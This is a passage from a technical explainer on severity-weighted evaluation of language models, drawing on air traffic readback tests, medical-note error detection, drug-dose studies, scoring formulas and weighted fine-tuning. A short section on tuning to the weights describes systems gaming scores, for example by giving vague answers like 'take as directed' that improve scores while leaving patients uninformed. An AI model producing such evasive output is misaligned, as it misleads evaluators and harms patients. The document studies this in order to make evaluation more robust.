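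Most of the gap between gpt-4o-mini and qwen-plus also comes from how they rated severity rather than how well they spotted errors. gpt-4o-mini was slightly better than qwen-plus at telling correct readbacks from wrong ones. It made that mistake in only 206 cases, so at least 253 of its 459 downgrades were readbacks it correctly marked as wrong but rated too mildly. Adding risk definitions, rules and worked examples to the prompt mostly improved its use of the severity scale. When Chang and colleagues did this, its downgrade rate fell from 0.459 to 0.049, while its accuracy at telling correct readbacks from wrong ones rose by less than one point.

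The harm from rating a critical error as only "high" depends on what people do with the rating. If a controller hears an alert for every wrong readback, the lower rating changes nothing, but if only critical errors trigger the alert, it is as bad as missing the error. It makes sense to report detection and grading separately so that users can pick the figure that applies.

Chang and colleagues scored how well three models named each type of error, from 0 to 1. The models were worst at identifying a missing condition, which, like the omissions in medical advice, leaves no wrong word in the readback. For this error, gpt-4o-mini scored 0.08, qwen-plus 0.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.38, each model's lowest score on any of the seven error types. They scored between 0.62 and 0.78 for a wrong call sign. The scores by type don't quite average out to the study's overall scores, so their order is more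 reliable than their exact values.

Each risk level is based on the type of error, so it can be wrong for individual cases. In one example, the controller says "turn left twenty degrees" and the pilot reads back "turn nineteen degrees". The test labels this a critical value error, but one degree hardly matters, and the missing "left" is probably more dangerous. Controllers also disagreed about some of the levels. Of the 40 controllers Chang and colleagues surveyed, half rated a missing condition as high risk, which became the official answer, but 45% rated it as critical or extreme. By the standard of that 45%, a model that answers "high" has made a dangerous downgrade.

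In another part of the study, models extract the details of an instruction, and the score uses weights based on the controllers' ratings. The section "Turning severity grades into a score" covers this scoring. Chang and colleagues also trained some of the models on readbacks, and the results are in "Training a model to get the critical details right".

### Planted errors in medical notes

Air traffic instructions are short and follow fixed rules, so a checker can often find the error by comparing two lines. A clinical note is harder to check because the checker may have only medical knowledge to compare it with.

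Each note in the MEDEC dataset is either correct or contains one error planted by annotators with clinical training. In one note, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. His examination results point to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (a thickened heart muscle), but the diagnosis given is aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 925 of these notes, 475 of which contained an error. The models, since overtaken by newer ones, had to detect whether a note contained an error, find the sentence with the error and correct it.

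When the prompt included ten randomly chosen examples, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were almost equally accurate at deciding whether a note contained an error, but they differed in how many errors they missed and how many false alarms they raised. The totals below add up the results that Ahmed and colleagues report for each type of error. The paper doesn't report GPT-5's false alarms, but their number can be calculated from the model's accuracy.

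| | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes judged correctly | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Notes with an error that the model flagged | 96% | 67% |
| Correct notes that the model flagged | About 55% | 24% |

Ahmed and colleagues recommend GPT-5 where missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. How much worse it has to be depends on how common errors are. Half of the notes in the test contained an error, but suppose that only 100 of 10,000 notes in a hospital do. GPT-5 would catch 96 of them and flag about 5,400 correct notes, while GPT-4.1 would catch 67 and flag about 2,400. GPT-5 would therefore catch 29 more errors but raise about 3,000 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing an error is more than about 100 times as bad as having to reread a correct note. Missing a tenfold overdose is easily that bad, but the study did not grade its errors by consequence.

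Adding relevant examples to the prompt slightly reduced false alarms. GPT-4.1 flagged 28% of correct notes when the prompt had no examples and 21% when it contained the ten most similar cases from a training set. Some of those cases were notes without errors, and Ahmed and colleagues suggest that including them made the model less likely to change sentences that were already correct.

GPT-4.1 also made small, critical errors when reading the notes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute 82 of its mistakes, on 8.9% of the notes, to negation. The model sometimes took a phrase such as "no evidence of" to mean the opposite. When the prompt included the similar cases, this happened in 72 notes, or 7.8%. A checker that misses a "no" can reject a correct note or approve a wrong one, much like the reviewer whose software dropped the bar over a symbol in a proof.

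These counts are rough. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate implies about 110 wrongly flagged notes, but the breakdown lists only 13 unnecessary corrections, so many of the false alarms must be counted under other headings, possibly including negation. MEDEC also has no separate category for reversed negations, so an evaluator who wants to test for them would have to plant them by adding "no" to some sentences and deleting it from others. The evaluator would also need to include harmless rewordings, such as changing "no evidence of" to "without evidence of".

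Two physicians had earlier reviewed parts of the same test set. They correctly judged whether a note contained an error for 79.6% and 71.6% of their notes, and they agreed on only 69% of the notes that both read. Some planted errors may therefore be debatable, or very hard to see without the patient's records. It is worth having a second expert confirm that a planted error is an error before using it to judge a model.

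### Testing the system that writes the text

All of these tests measure how well a checker finds errors in a text. To measure how often a system makes such errors itself, an evaluator has to give it questions and check the answers. Drug doses are a natural subject for such a test. *Don’t stop the heart*, a preprint on AI and potassium dosing, notes that even small errors in potassium dosing can cause lethal heart rhythms.

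Two reports from autumn 2026 describe dose errors of this kind. One concerns OpenEvidence, a free, ad-supported AI search engine for doctors that draws its answers from medical journals (Fortune, 2026). *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the school found mistakes in OpenEvidence's dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When they asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarized research that did not apply to the question.

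The second mistake shows why checking that a source exists isn't enough. A summary can describe a real paper accurately and still give the wrong advice, because the paper studied different patients or a different treatment. A checker would find this error by comparing the summary with the question, but not by comparing it with the paper.

The other report comes from Doximity, which sells an AI assistant for doctors called Ask and competes with OpenEvidence. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, covers the company's research, which found that general AI models made many dosing errors and that Doximity's own dose verification tool did better. Hughes presents the research as part of Doximity's effort to stand out as large AI companies move into health care.

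The result is still plausible. Doximity says that Ask uses validated tools to look up doses instead of generating them from the model's memory, which should prevent many invented doses. But a test of doses favors a product built to look them up, and the company that ran the test benefits from the outcome. An independent group would need to repeat the test with its own questions before a hospital relied on the comparison. The tool could also find the correct dose for the wrong condition, such as the cancer dose of methotrexate for a patient with arthritis.

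Dose tests can also be too simple. *Don't stop the heart* criticizes the benchmark MedAgentBench for testing potassium doses with a single rule when real care is more complex. A system could learn that rule, pass every case, and still give too much potassium to a patient whose kidneys remove it slowly. A better test would include pairs of patients who differ in one such detail and need different doses.

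Reports of individual errors, such as the high dose from OpenEvidence, show that a system can make them. Estimating how often it makes them requires many questions like the ones doctors ask.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a system makes a severe error in a share p of its outputs. If the outputs are independent, the chance that n of them contain no severe error is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test with no severe errors, the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

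(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Cases without a severe error | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that a system makes a severe error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs takes about 30,000 test cases with no severe errors. Even that rate may be too high, because a service that answers a million dosing questions a day would still give 100 dangerous answers.

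Test cases have to be independent and typical of real use. Thirty thousand questions made from 300 templates by changing the patient's name are closer to 300 cases than to 30,000, because a system that handles one version correctly will usually handle the others too.

A good system can also fail the test. If its true rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of making at least one severe error in 30,000 cases. With one error, the evaluator needs about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim. It is better to plan for these extra cases before testing than to discard the failed test and run another, since a system that gets enough attempts will eventually pass by luck.

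Planted errors can't reduce this number. Chang and colleagues planted the 700 wrong readbacks in the readback test, and they warn against using the test to estimate how often such errors occur on the radio or to judge whether a model is ready for use. In the earlier formula for expected loss, planted errors help estimate the chance that nobody catches an error, but the chance that the error occurs has to be estimated from ordinary output.

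The two kinds of test work well together, though. If a checker screens ordinary output and people confirm what it flags, the confirmed errors are only those that the checker noticed. Its detection rate on planted errors gives a correction:

estimated error rate = confirmed errors / (outputs × detection rate)

For example, if people confirm 12 severe errors among 10,000 outputs and the checker catches 80% of planted ones, the estimated rate is 12/(10,000 × 0.8), or 15 in 10,000. The same correction applies when no severe errors are found, so with a checker that catches only half of them, the number of clean cases needed doubles from 30,000 to 60,000.

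A checker may not find real errors as easily as planted ones, so its score on a test with planted errors can be misleading. A program that changes digits at random can produce an absurd altitude that any checker would notice, while a model's own mistakes tend to be plausible. The mix of errors also matters. Suppose a checker catches 95% of wrong values but only 30% of missing conditions. In a test with equal numbers of both, it catches 62.5% of the errors. If nine out of ten real errors are missing conditions, it catches only 36.5% of the real errors. An evaluator can reduce this problem by collecting even a few dozen real errors, planting errors in the same proportions, and reporting the detection rate for each type.

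Screening can save experts a lot of reading if the checker raises few false alarms. If an expert needs five minutes per case, reading 30,000 cases takes 2,500 hours. With a checker that catches 90% of severe errors and flags 5% of harmless outputs, the evaluator needs about 33,000 cases, but experts read only the 1,700 or so that it flags, which takes about 140 hours. If the checker flags 45% of harmless outputs, as the VITAL gate did with unaltered responses, the reading time rises to about 1,250 hours.

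## Turning severity grades into a score

After grading every error in a test, the evaluator has to combine the grades into a result people can use to choose a system. Four methods are common, and they can favor different systems given the same grades.

| Method | Result | What a reader of the score can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The total severity of the errors, usually divided by the length of the text or the total weight | Whether the total comes from one ruinous error or many trivial ones |
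| Weighted geometric mean | Close to 1 if every detail is right, close to 0 if an important one is wrong | What else is wrong once the score is near 0 |
| Gate | Zero for any output with a critical error | How close a failed output came to passing |
| Distribution | The number of errors at each grade | Whether the bad errors fall in the same outputs |

### Adding up severities

MQM penalties are weighted sums, and so are both components of the weighted F1 score in the NOHARM benchmark. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of writing into text, is a good test of this method because the evaluator has the correct text and can list every difference between it and the OCR output.

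The standard score for OCR is the *character error rate* (CER). If q edits separate the output from a correct text of m characters, then

CER = q / m

Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, propose a weighted version called semCER. It replaces the charge of 1 for each edit with a severity s between 0 and 1:

semCER = (s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_q) / m

In one line of 35 characters, a model made six edits, for a CER of 6/35, or 0.171. The severities of those edits added up to 1.90, so semCER was 1.90/35, or 0.054.

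A model judge grades the severity of each edit by how hard it is for a reader to notice and repair. The examples come from the judge's instructions.

| Level | Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cosmetic | "3pM" for "3pm" |
| 1 | 0.25 | An obvious error that the context corrects | "imbroving" for "improving" |
| 2 | 0.5 | A real word that the reader may notice is wrong | "turn lift" for "turn left" |
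| 3 | 0.75 | The reader can see an error but can't repair it | "23th floor" for "13th floor" |
| 4 | 1 | Reads perfectly but is false | A meeting at "8pm" instead of "3pm" |

Nguyen and Zang average the values of all five levels, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, so two errors with the same most likely level can still get different scores. If the judge gives level 1 (value 0.25) a probability of 60% and level 2 (value 0.5) 40%, the severity is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35.

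To test these severities, they had four or five readers per language rate 80 to 87 errors in English, Vietnamese and Chinese. They then sorted the errors in several ways. The table shows the damage in the top tenth of each list as a percentage of the damage in the readers' own top tenth.

| How the errors were sorted | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the judge's severity | 82% | 81% | 92% |
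| By the best method without a judge | 66% | 77% | 66% |
| By each error's share of CER | 29% | 55% | 42% |

Sorting by CER does badly because all it does is put errors in short lines first. The best method without a judge is a fairer comparison, since it can use simple facts like whether an edit produces a real word. Sorting by severity did better than both, but over longer stretches of the list its lead over the best method without a judge was statistically significant only in Chinese. A tenth of each list is only eight or nine errors.

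For whole transcriptions, semCER tracked readers' ratings better than plain CER did in English and Vietnamese, but normalized CER, a simpler score, did about as well as semCER or better. Readers rated 173 to 185 transcriptions per language, and the table gives each score's rank correlation with their ratings.

| Score | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CER | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
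| Normalized CER | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| semCER | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Normalized CER ignores spaces, punctuation, symbols and capitalization, and counts every other edit equally. It performed significantly better than semCER in English and about as well in the other two languages. Nguyen and Zang recommend it for scoring a whole transcription. Normalization is a crude severity scale that gives cosmetic edits a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. Those two grades probably capture most of what readers care about when a text has many errors to average over.

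Severity helped more with choosing between two transcriptions of the same line. On pairs that CER and semCER ranked in opposite orders, readers agreed with semCER 71% of the time in English, 79% in Vietnamese and 78% in Chinese, and with normalized CER 58%, 80% and 60%. The researchers picked these pairs because the two scores disagreed, so the test doesn't show how often the choice of score matters in practice.

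The result also depends on the judge. Its provider replaced the model during the study, and Nguyen and Zang regraded some errors that the judge had first left undecided. On a test they had set in advance, using pairs where the transcription with the higher CER was mostly right, semCER failed with the earlier severities but passed with the final ones.

semCER grades how hard an error is to repair, so a meeting at 8 pm instead of 3 pm gets the top grade, just as a dose of 8 mg instead of 3 mg probably would. In the formula for expected loss, this grade is a rough stand-in for the chance that nobody catches the error. Someone would still have to supply the cost. The sum can also charge one mistake several times. Changing "weekly" to "daily" takes four edits and can add up to 4 to the total, while changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds at most 1.

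### When minor details outvote a critical one

A weighted sum is a *compensatory score*, meaning that many correct minor details can make up for one wrong critical detail. In a 4,000-character leaflet, one undetectable wrong digit raises semCER by 1/4,000, the same amount as four obvious typos with a severity of 0.25 each.

Scores based on a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge checks one at a time, have the same problem. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly names Paris. The other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If the rubric has one criterion each for the correct city, the heading and the closing, and weights them equally, the wrong answer scores two points and the correct answer scores one.

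Their remedy is to have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and to calculate weights from the results. If the model considers correctness more important than either point of style, and each such verdict stands for a ratio of α, the weights are

α/(α + 2), 1/(α + 2) and 1/(α + 2)

The correct answer then wins only if α is greater than 2, or greater than 10 if there are ten points of style. A weighted sum can guarantee that an answer with the critical detail right outscores one with it wrong only if that detail's weight exceeds the combined weight of everything else the wrong answer could get right. On six benchmarks, Yang and colleagues' weights matched people's preferences between answers better than equal weights did, but those preferences don't measure the answers' consequences.

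*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark that sorts the checks for each question into three tiers, scores each tier separately, and combines the scores with fixed weights. Fifty minor checks on background therefore count for no more in total than five would. A response that gets only the answer-critical tier right earns roughly a passing score.

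GAMUT also gives 0 points for leaving out a fact and a negative score, μ, for contradicting it. A model that is right with probability p gains by stating the fact only if

p + (1 − p)μ > 0

If the penalty for a contradiction is 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is 3 points, only when it is more than 75% sure. A heavy penalty suits readers who will look up a missing dose, but for readers who will go without the drug, omitting the dose may be as harmful as getting it wrong.

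Many rubrics have little protection against compensation. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, calculated how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. When all weights are positive, this is

score kept = 1 − (smallest weight of a core criterion / total weight)

Across 60 rubrics written by people for office work and computer tasks, an answer that failed only the core criterion with the least weight would score 0.95 on average. This is the worst case for each rubric. If that criterion were the frequency of a methotrexate dose, an answer that said "daily" instead of "weekly" would score 95%.

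### Multiplying instead of adding

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the results for each detail, so one value near zero pulls down the whole score even when the others are high. Chang and colleagues, who built the readback test described earlier, use this mean in a second test on air traffic control. A model reads one of 500 real instructions and lists the actions, such as a climb or a turn, and the details of each. Five controllers wrote the correct answers.

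The weights come from 40 controllers, who rated from 0 to 10 how severe it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of detail. The researchers divided each average rating by the highest average and rounded the results to a few levels.

| Detail | Average rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Runway | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Call sign | 8.78 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 0.8 |
| Taxiway | 6.67 | 0.8 |
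| Waypoint | 6.65 | 0.8 |
| Condition | 5.10 | 0.5 |
| Frequency | 3.90 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.4 |

Controllers disagreed most about how serious it is to omit a condition, such as "after passing ALPHA", so the weight of 0.5 is a compromise between those who consider it minor and those who consider it grave.

Let m be 1 if the model gets a detail right and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted sum, AR-Lin, is the share of the total weight that the model recovered:

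AR-Lin = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The geometric version, AR-Geo, averages logarithms instead:

AR-Geo = exp(Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ)

The small constant ε, set at 0.00001, prevents the formula from taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Both scores are zero if the model misses the action itself.

In the instruction "BAW123, climb FL250 after ALPHA", the call sign and the altitude each have a weight of 1.0 and the condition has 0.5, for a total of 2.5. If the model misses the altitude, AR-Lin is 1.5/2.5 = 0.60. AR-Geo is exp(−11.5 × 1.0/2.5) = 0.01, where −11.5 is ln(0.00001). The last column shows the result with a larger constant.

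| What the model misses | AR-Lin | AR-Geo | AR-Geo with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The condition | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The altitude | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The constant therefore controls how harsh the score is. Chang and colleagues report that varying it across four orders of magnitude left the scores and rankings unchanged. The rankings may well be stable, but the scores could stay the same only if models almost always recovered all of the weight or none of it. The best model recovered 77% of the weight on average and got everything right on only 44% of instructions, so partial answers must have been common.

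For an instruction with a single action, the formula simplifies to almost exactly

AR-Geo = ε^(1 − AR-Lin)

AR-Geo is then AR-Lin rescaled to a steeper curve, so the two always agree on which of two outputs is better. They can disagree only after averaging over several actions or instructions. For example, one model might handle half of its instructions perfectly and miss the altitude in the other half, while another misses the condition every time. Both average 0.80 on AR-Lin, but they score 0.51 and 0.10 respectively on AR-Geo. The geometric mean favors the model that makes errors in fewer outputs, even though those errors are more serious. That preference makes sense if people discard any incomplete instruction, but if they act on it, the missing altitudes could easily be worse.

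Missing the same detail also lowers the score more in a short instruction. An instruction to contact another controller might contain a call sign (1.0), a radio frequency (0.4) and the name of the control unit (0.2). Missing the frequency gives an AR-Geo of about 0.06, lower than the 0.10 for missing the condition on a climb, even though the frequency has a smaller weight than the condition.

The next table shows results for models that had no training on the task and no examples in the prompt. F1 here weights every detail equally.

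| Model | F1 | AR-Lin | AR-Geo | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44% |
| gpt-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.451 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.338 | 26% |
| qwen-plus | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.343 | 28% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.431 | 36% |
| qwen3-14b | 0.546 | 0.561 | 0.255 | 20% |
| qwen3-8b | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 8% |

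F1 and AR-Geo use different scales, and AR-Geo would be lower than F1 even if a model's errors had nothing to do with danger. A model that gets each of three details right 90% of the time, independently, has an F1 of about 0.90, but it gets all three right only 0.9³ = 73% of the time, and its AR-Geo would also be about 0.73. Chang and colleagues instead interpret the drop, from 0.737 to 0.541 for gpt-5.4, as a gap between ordinary accuracy and safety.

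Nearly all of the drop comes from multiplying instead of adding. The severity weights don't explain it, since gpt-5.4's AR-Geo with equal weights for all details is 0.530, slightly lower than with the controllers' weights.

Controllers' judgments are better evidence for AR-Geo. They rated 200 outputs from 1 to 5 on whether the output preserved the operational meaning of the instruction. Weighting F1 by risk raised its correlation with these ratings from 0.44 to 0.53. The geometric form also helped, with a correlation of 0.68 for AR-Geo compared with 0.59 for AR-Lin.

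In another test, controllers chose the safer of two outputs. AR-Geo matched their choice on 76% of the pairs, AR-Lin on 64% and F1 on 41%. F1 was bound to do badly because, in each pair, the output with the higher F1 had lost a critical detail. More surprisingly, if this was true of all the pairs, F1's 41% match rate means that the controllers chose the output with the missing detail 41% of the time.

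AR-Geo can also heavily penalize harmless differences. Of the 500 instructions, 93 contained a numeric heading. The models kept the number in 74% to 94% of these but often put it in the wrong field. For example, they listed "turn left heading two eight zero" as one item instead of separating the turn from the heading. The scoring then counts the heading as missing, which would lower a weighted sum somewhat but removes most of a geometric mean. Anyone who uses a geometric mean should first check that the program matching outputs to correct answers accepts equivalent answers.

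### Gates

A gate goes further and gives an output with a critical error no credit at all, as the stricter VITAL metric does.

An earlier air traffic study from the same group shows how much the choice between a sum and a gate can matter. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, tested 11 models on 1,000 ground-control transmissions from Singapore's Changi Airport. They calculated a weighted score and also counted how often a model got the action and every critical detail right. The three models with the highest weighted scores were:

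| Model | Weighted score | Everything critical right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.692 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.688 | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.678 | 42% |

A buyer who relied on the weighted score would see three nearly equal models and might choose Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.1 is far ahead when the gate is applied. The gate is more useful if a person has to redo any instruction that isn't fully right, and the weighted score is more useful if partial answers save that person some work.

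A gate is harder to pass when it covers more details. A model that gets each detail right 99% of the time, independently, passes a gate on 3 details 97% of the time but a gate on 50 details only 61% of the time. A gate should cover only critical details, because one that covers mostly trivial details mainly measures text length.

Evaluators can also combine a gate with partial credit. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, do this in a benchmark of 100 programming tasks. The people who wrote the tasks gave each criterion a weight and marked some criteria as "blockers", which a change to the software must meet. The score is

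- 0, if the change fails a gate, for example by altering the project's own tests;
- the weighted sum or a cap such as 0.60, whichever is lower, if it passes the gates but fails a blocker;
- the weighted sum, if it passes both.

A change that meets 85% of the weighted criteria scores 0.60 if it fails a blocker that caps the score at that level. If it also alters the project's tests, it scores 0. The rules reflect what a project's maintainer would refuse to accept, which is a practical definition of "critical" when nobody can estimate the harm.

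Blockers lowered the score in 7.8% of 3,495 runs by seven models, and gates reduced another 2.3% to zero. Only 14 tasks had a gate, and on those tasks gates zeroed about one run in six. Claude Opus 5.5 lost the most, 3.7 points, but still came first with 67.3%. The overall ranking would have been the same without these rules, but results on individual tasks could be very different. On one task about canceling jobs in a queue, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranked sixth overall, averaged 75.6%.

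Pass-or-fail grading alone would have revealed little about the weaker models. Four of them earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, reports a weighted score for ranking models and a strict one for whether someone could use an answer without correcting it. In some of its tasks, a wrong core conclusion sets both scores to zero. Reporting both takes almost no extra work, since they come from the same grades.

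### Reporting the distribution

An evaluator who can't defend any weights can publish the number of errors at each grade. In this hypothetical example, two systems each produced 1,000 outputs.

| System | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 120 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 20 | 1 |

With weights of 1, 5 and 25, C's total is 195 and D's is 185, so D is better. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, C's total is 320 and D's is 360, so C is better. The ranking changes because D makes 60 fewer minor errors but 10 more major ones. The choice therefore depends on whether a major error is more than six times as bad as a minor one, which each buyer can judge for their own use.

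As with two grades, the counts sometimes settle the matter whatever the weights. Let N₁ be the number of errors that are minor or worse, N₂ the number that are major or worse, and N₃ the number that are critical. For any weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the weighted total is

w₁N₁ + (w₂ − w₁)N₂ + (w₃ − w₂)N₃

For any weights that rise with severity, none of the multipliers is negative, so a system with no more errors than another on each of the three counts has a total at least as low. Neither C nor D meets this condition, because C has more errors overall (131 to 81) but fewer that are major or worse (11 to 21).

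Wang also recommends reporting the distribution of severities alongside accuracy, but summarizes that distribution with the slope b, which can mislead when each model has its own cutoff. With only three to five grades, the counts fit on one line of a table.

### Whether the weights are arbitrary

The most common objection to weighted scores is that somebody made the weights up. Aich and colleagues found evidence that experts' weights can be poor. They had GPT-5.5 play a panel of five experts and judge which criteria in 48 of their rubrics were essential. In 10 of the rubrics, the criteria the panel considered more essential tended to have less weight. Some of these disagreements may be the panel's mistakes, but an evaluator should still have a second group of experts rank the criteria before trusting the first group's weights.

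The usual reply is to run a *sensitivity check*, which means recalculating the scores with other weights. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) bases half of its score on automatic checks and half on a rubric. Under four alternatives that gave the rubric more weight, the average scores changed by less than 1.5 points and the three systems stayed in the same order. Chang and colleagues raised and lowered the weights of the most important details by 20%, which changed AR-Geo by no more than 0.002. Weighting all details equally also left the eight models in the same order.

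These results answer the objection, but they also suggest that the weights had little effect. If equal weights give the same ranking, an evaluator who only wants a ranking could have skipped the survey of 40 controllers. The weights in the group's earlier study also had little effect, changing each of the 11 models' F1 scores by less than 0.03.

Decisions about what a model has to get right can matter much more than the weights. When Chang and colleagues made conditions optional, gpt-5.4's AR-Geo rose from 0.54 to 0.71. gpt-4o-mini and qwen-plus had been nearly tied at 0.338 and 0.343, but with the change they scored 0.589 and 0.481. A sensitivity check should therefore vary the required details and the way of combining them, as well as the weights.

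### Scores that depend on a few cases

A large weight can make a whole score depend on one or two errors. In the earlier example, one error with a weight of 1,000 accounts for nearly all of system B's loss of 1.02 per output. If these figures come from a single test of 1,000 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of such errors is 0.025 to 5.6 per 1,000. B's loss could then be from about 0.04 to 5.6 per output. System A's loss of 0.1 lies within that range, so the test doesn't establish which system is better.

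An interval shows this. A common way to calculate one is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the test's own outputs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time. Chang and colleagues did this 1,000 times and got an AR-Geo of 0.504 to 0.578 for gpt-5.4 and 0.445 to 0.527 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The bootstrap fails when the test contains no costly errors, because the new samples won't contain any either. The evaluator then has to use the rule that the true rate of costly errors could be as high as 3/n.

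The new samples should be different tasks, not just new runs of the same ones. Vrdoljak and colleagues found that repeating the same 100 programming tasks left an uncertainty of only 0.4 to 1.9 points, while the choice of tasks added up to 3.3 to 5.5 points. They also compared models task by task, which is more precise than checking whether two intervals overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to 9.7, so either model could be better.

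Geometric means and gates are more stable than sums with large weights because no output can lose more than its full score. But this also means that a fatal error lowers the score no more than an error that only makes the output useless.

### Tuning a system to the weights

Developers who know the weights can work on whatever improves the score most. The default MQM weights are 25 for a critical error and 1 for a minor one, so removing one critical error and adding 24 minor ones lowers the penalty by one point. That may be a good trade for a methotrexate leaflet, but if the weight of 25 was chosen for another field, the trade may make the text worse.

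Publishing the plain error rate next to the weighted score reveals such trades, because here the number of errors would rise by 23 while the penalty fell. Keeping test questions private also helps, and Vrdoljak and colleagues hold back 76 of their 100 tasks. A developer can still concentrate on the most heavily weighted kinds of error, but the evaluator may want that.

Vague answers are harder to catch. A system that writes "take as directed" instead of a frequency makes no false statement, so both its plain error rate and its weighted score improve, although the patient doesn't know when to take the drug. Graders need the same list of required details to catch this as they do to catch any other omission.

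## Training a model to get the critical details right

Developers can also use severity grades in training, so that a model makes fewer dangerous errors. They usually do this by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular job.

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the right one. The usual measure of error is *cross-entropy*. If pᵢ is the probability of the right token at position i in a text of n tokens, then

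cross-entropy = (−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − ... − ln pₙ) / n

In a methotrexate leaflet of 200 tokens, "weekly" has 1/200 of the weight, the same as a comma. A *weighted loss* gives each token its own weight αᵢ:

weighted loss = Σ αᵢ(−ln pᵢ) / Σ αᵢ

If "weekly" has a weight of 10 and the other 199 tokens have a weight of 1 each, its share of the total weight rises from 0.5% to 4.8% (10/209).

A token's influence on training also depends on how much probability the model gives it. Suppose the model gives "weekly" a probability of 60% and every other correct token 99%. Then "weekly" already accounts for 20% of the unweighted loss, and a weight of 10 raises that to 72%. Ordinary training therefore concentrates on tokens the model predicts poorly, regardless of how dangerous an error in them would be.

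Cross-entropy treats all wrong tokens alike. If a model gives the correct token, "weekly", a probability of 60%, the loss is the same whether the other 40% is on "daily", which would be an overdose, or on "every" as the start of "every week", which is a harmless rewording. Giving that position ten times the weight multiplies the loss by ten in both cases, so the loss still doesn't distinguish between them.

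### A direct test in air traffic control

Chang and colleagues compared plain and weighted training on listing the actions and details in a controller's instruction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,035 examples. The weighted version put the most weight on altitudes, headings, call signs and runways, less on waypoints and taxiways, and the least on details such as radio frequencies and speeds.

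The table gives results on the 500 test instructions. F1 counts every detail equally, while AR-Geo falls close to zero for an action if the model misses an important detail.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | F1 | AR-Geo | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, instructions only | 0.308 | 0.109 | 8% |
| Untrained, with rules and examples in the prompt | 0.684 | 0.489 | 37% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.700 | 0.515 | 40% |
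| Weighted fine-tuning | 0.772 | 0.686 | 58% |

The loss wasn't the only difference between the two runs, so the comparison is weaker evidence for weighting than it looks. The weighted model had 50% more training, with three passes through the examples instead of two. The names of the saved models, which end in "risk-lora-v3" and "lora-fast", suggest that the weighted version may also have had more tuning. Each result appears to come from a single run.

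The rise in F1 also fits this explanation. If weighting had only improved the model's accuracy on critical details at the expense of minor ones, F1 might have stayed flat, because it counts both equally. Chang and colleagues see the rise as a sign that weighting improves accuracy in general, but an extra pass through the data could do the same.

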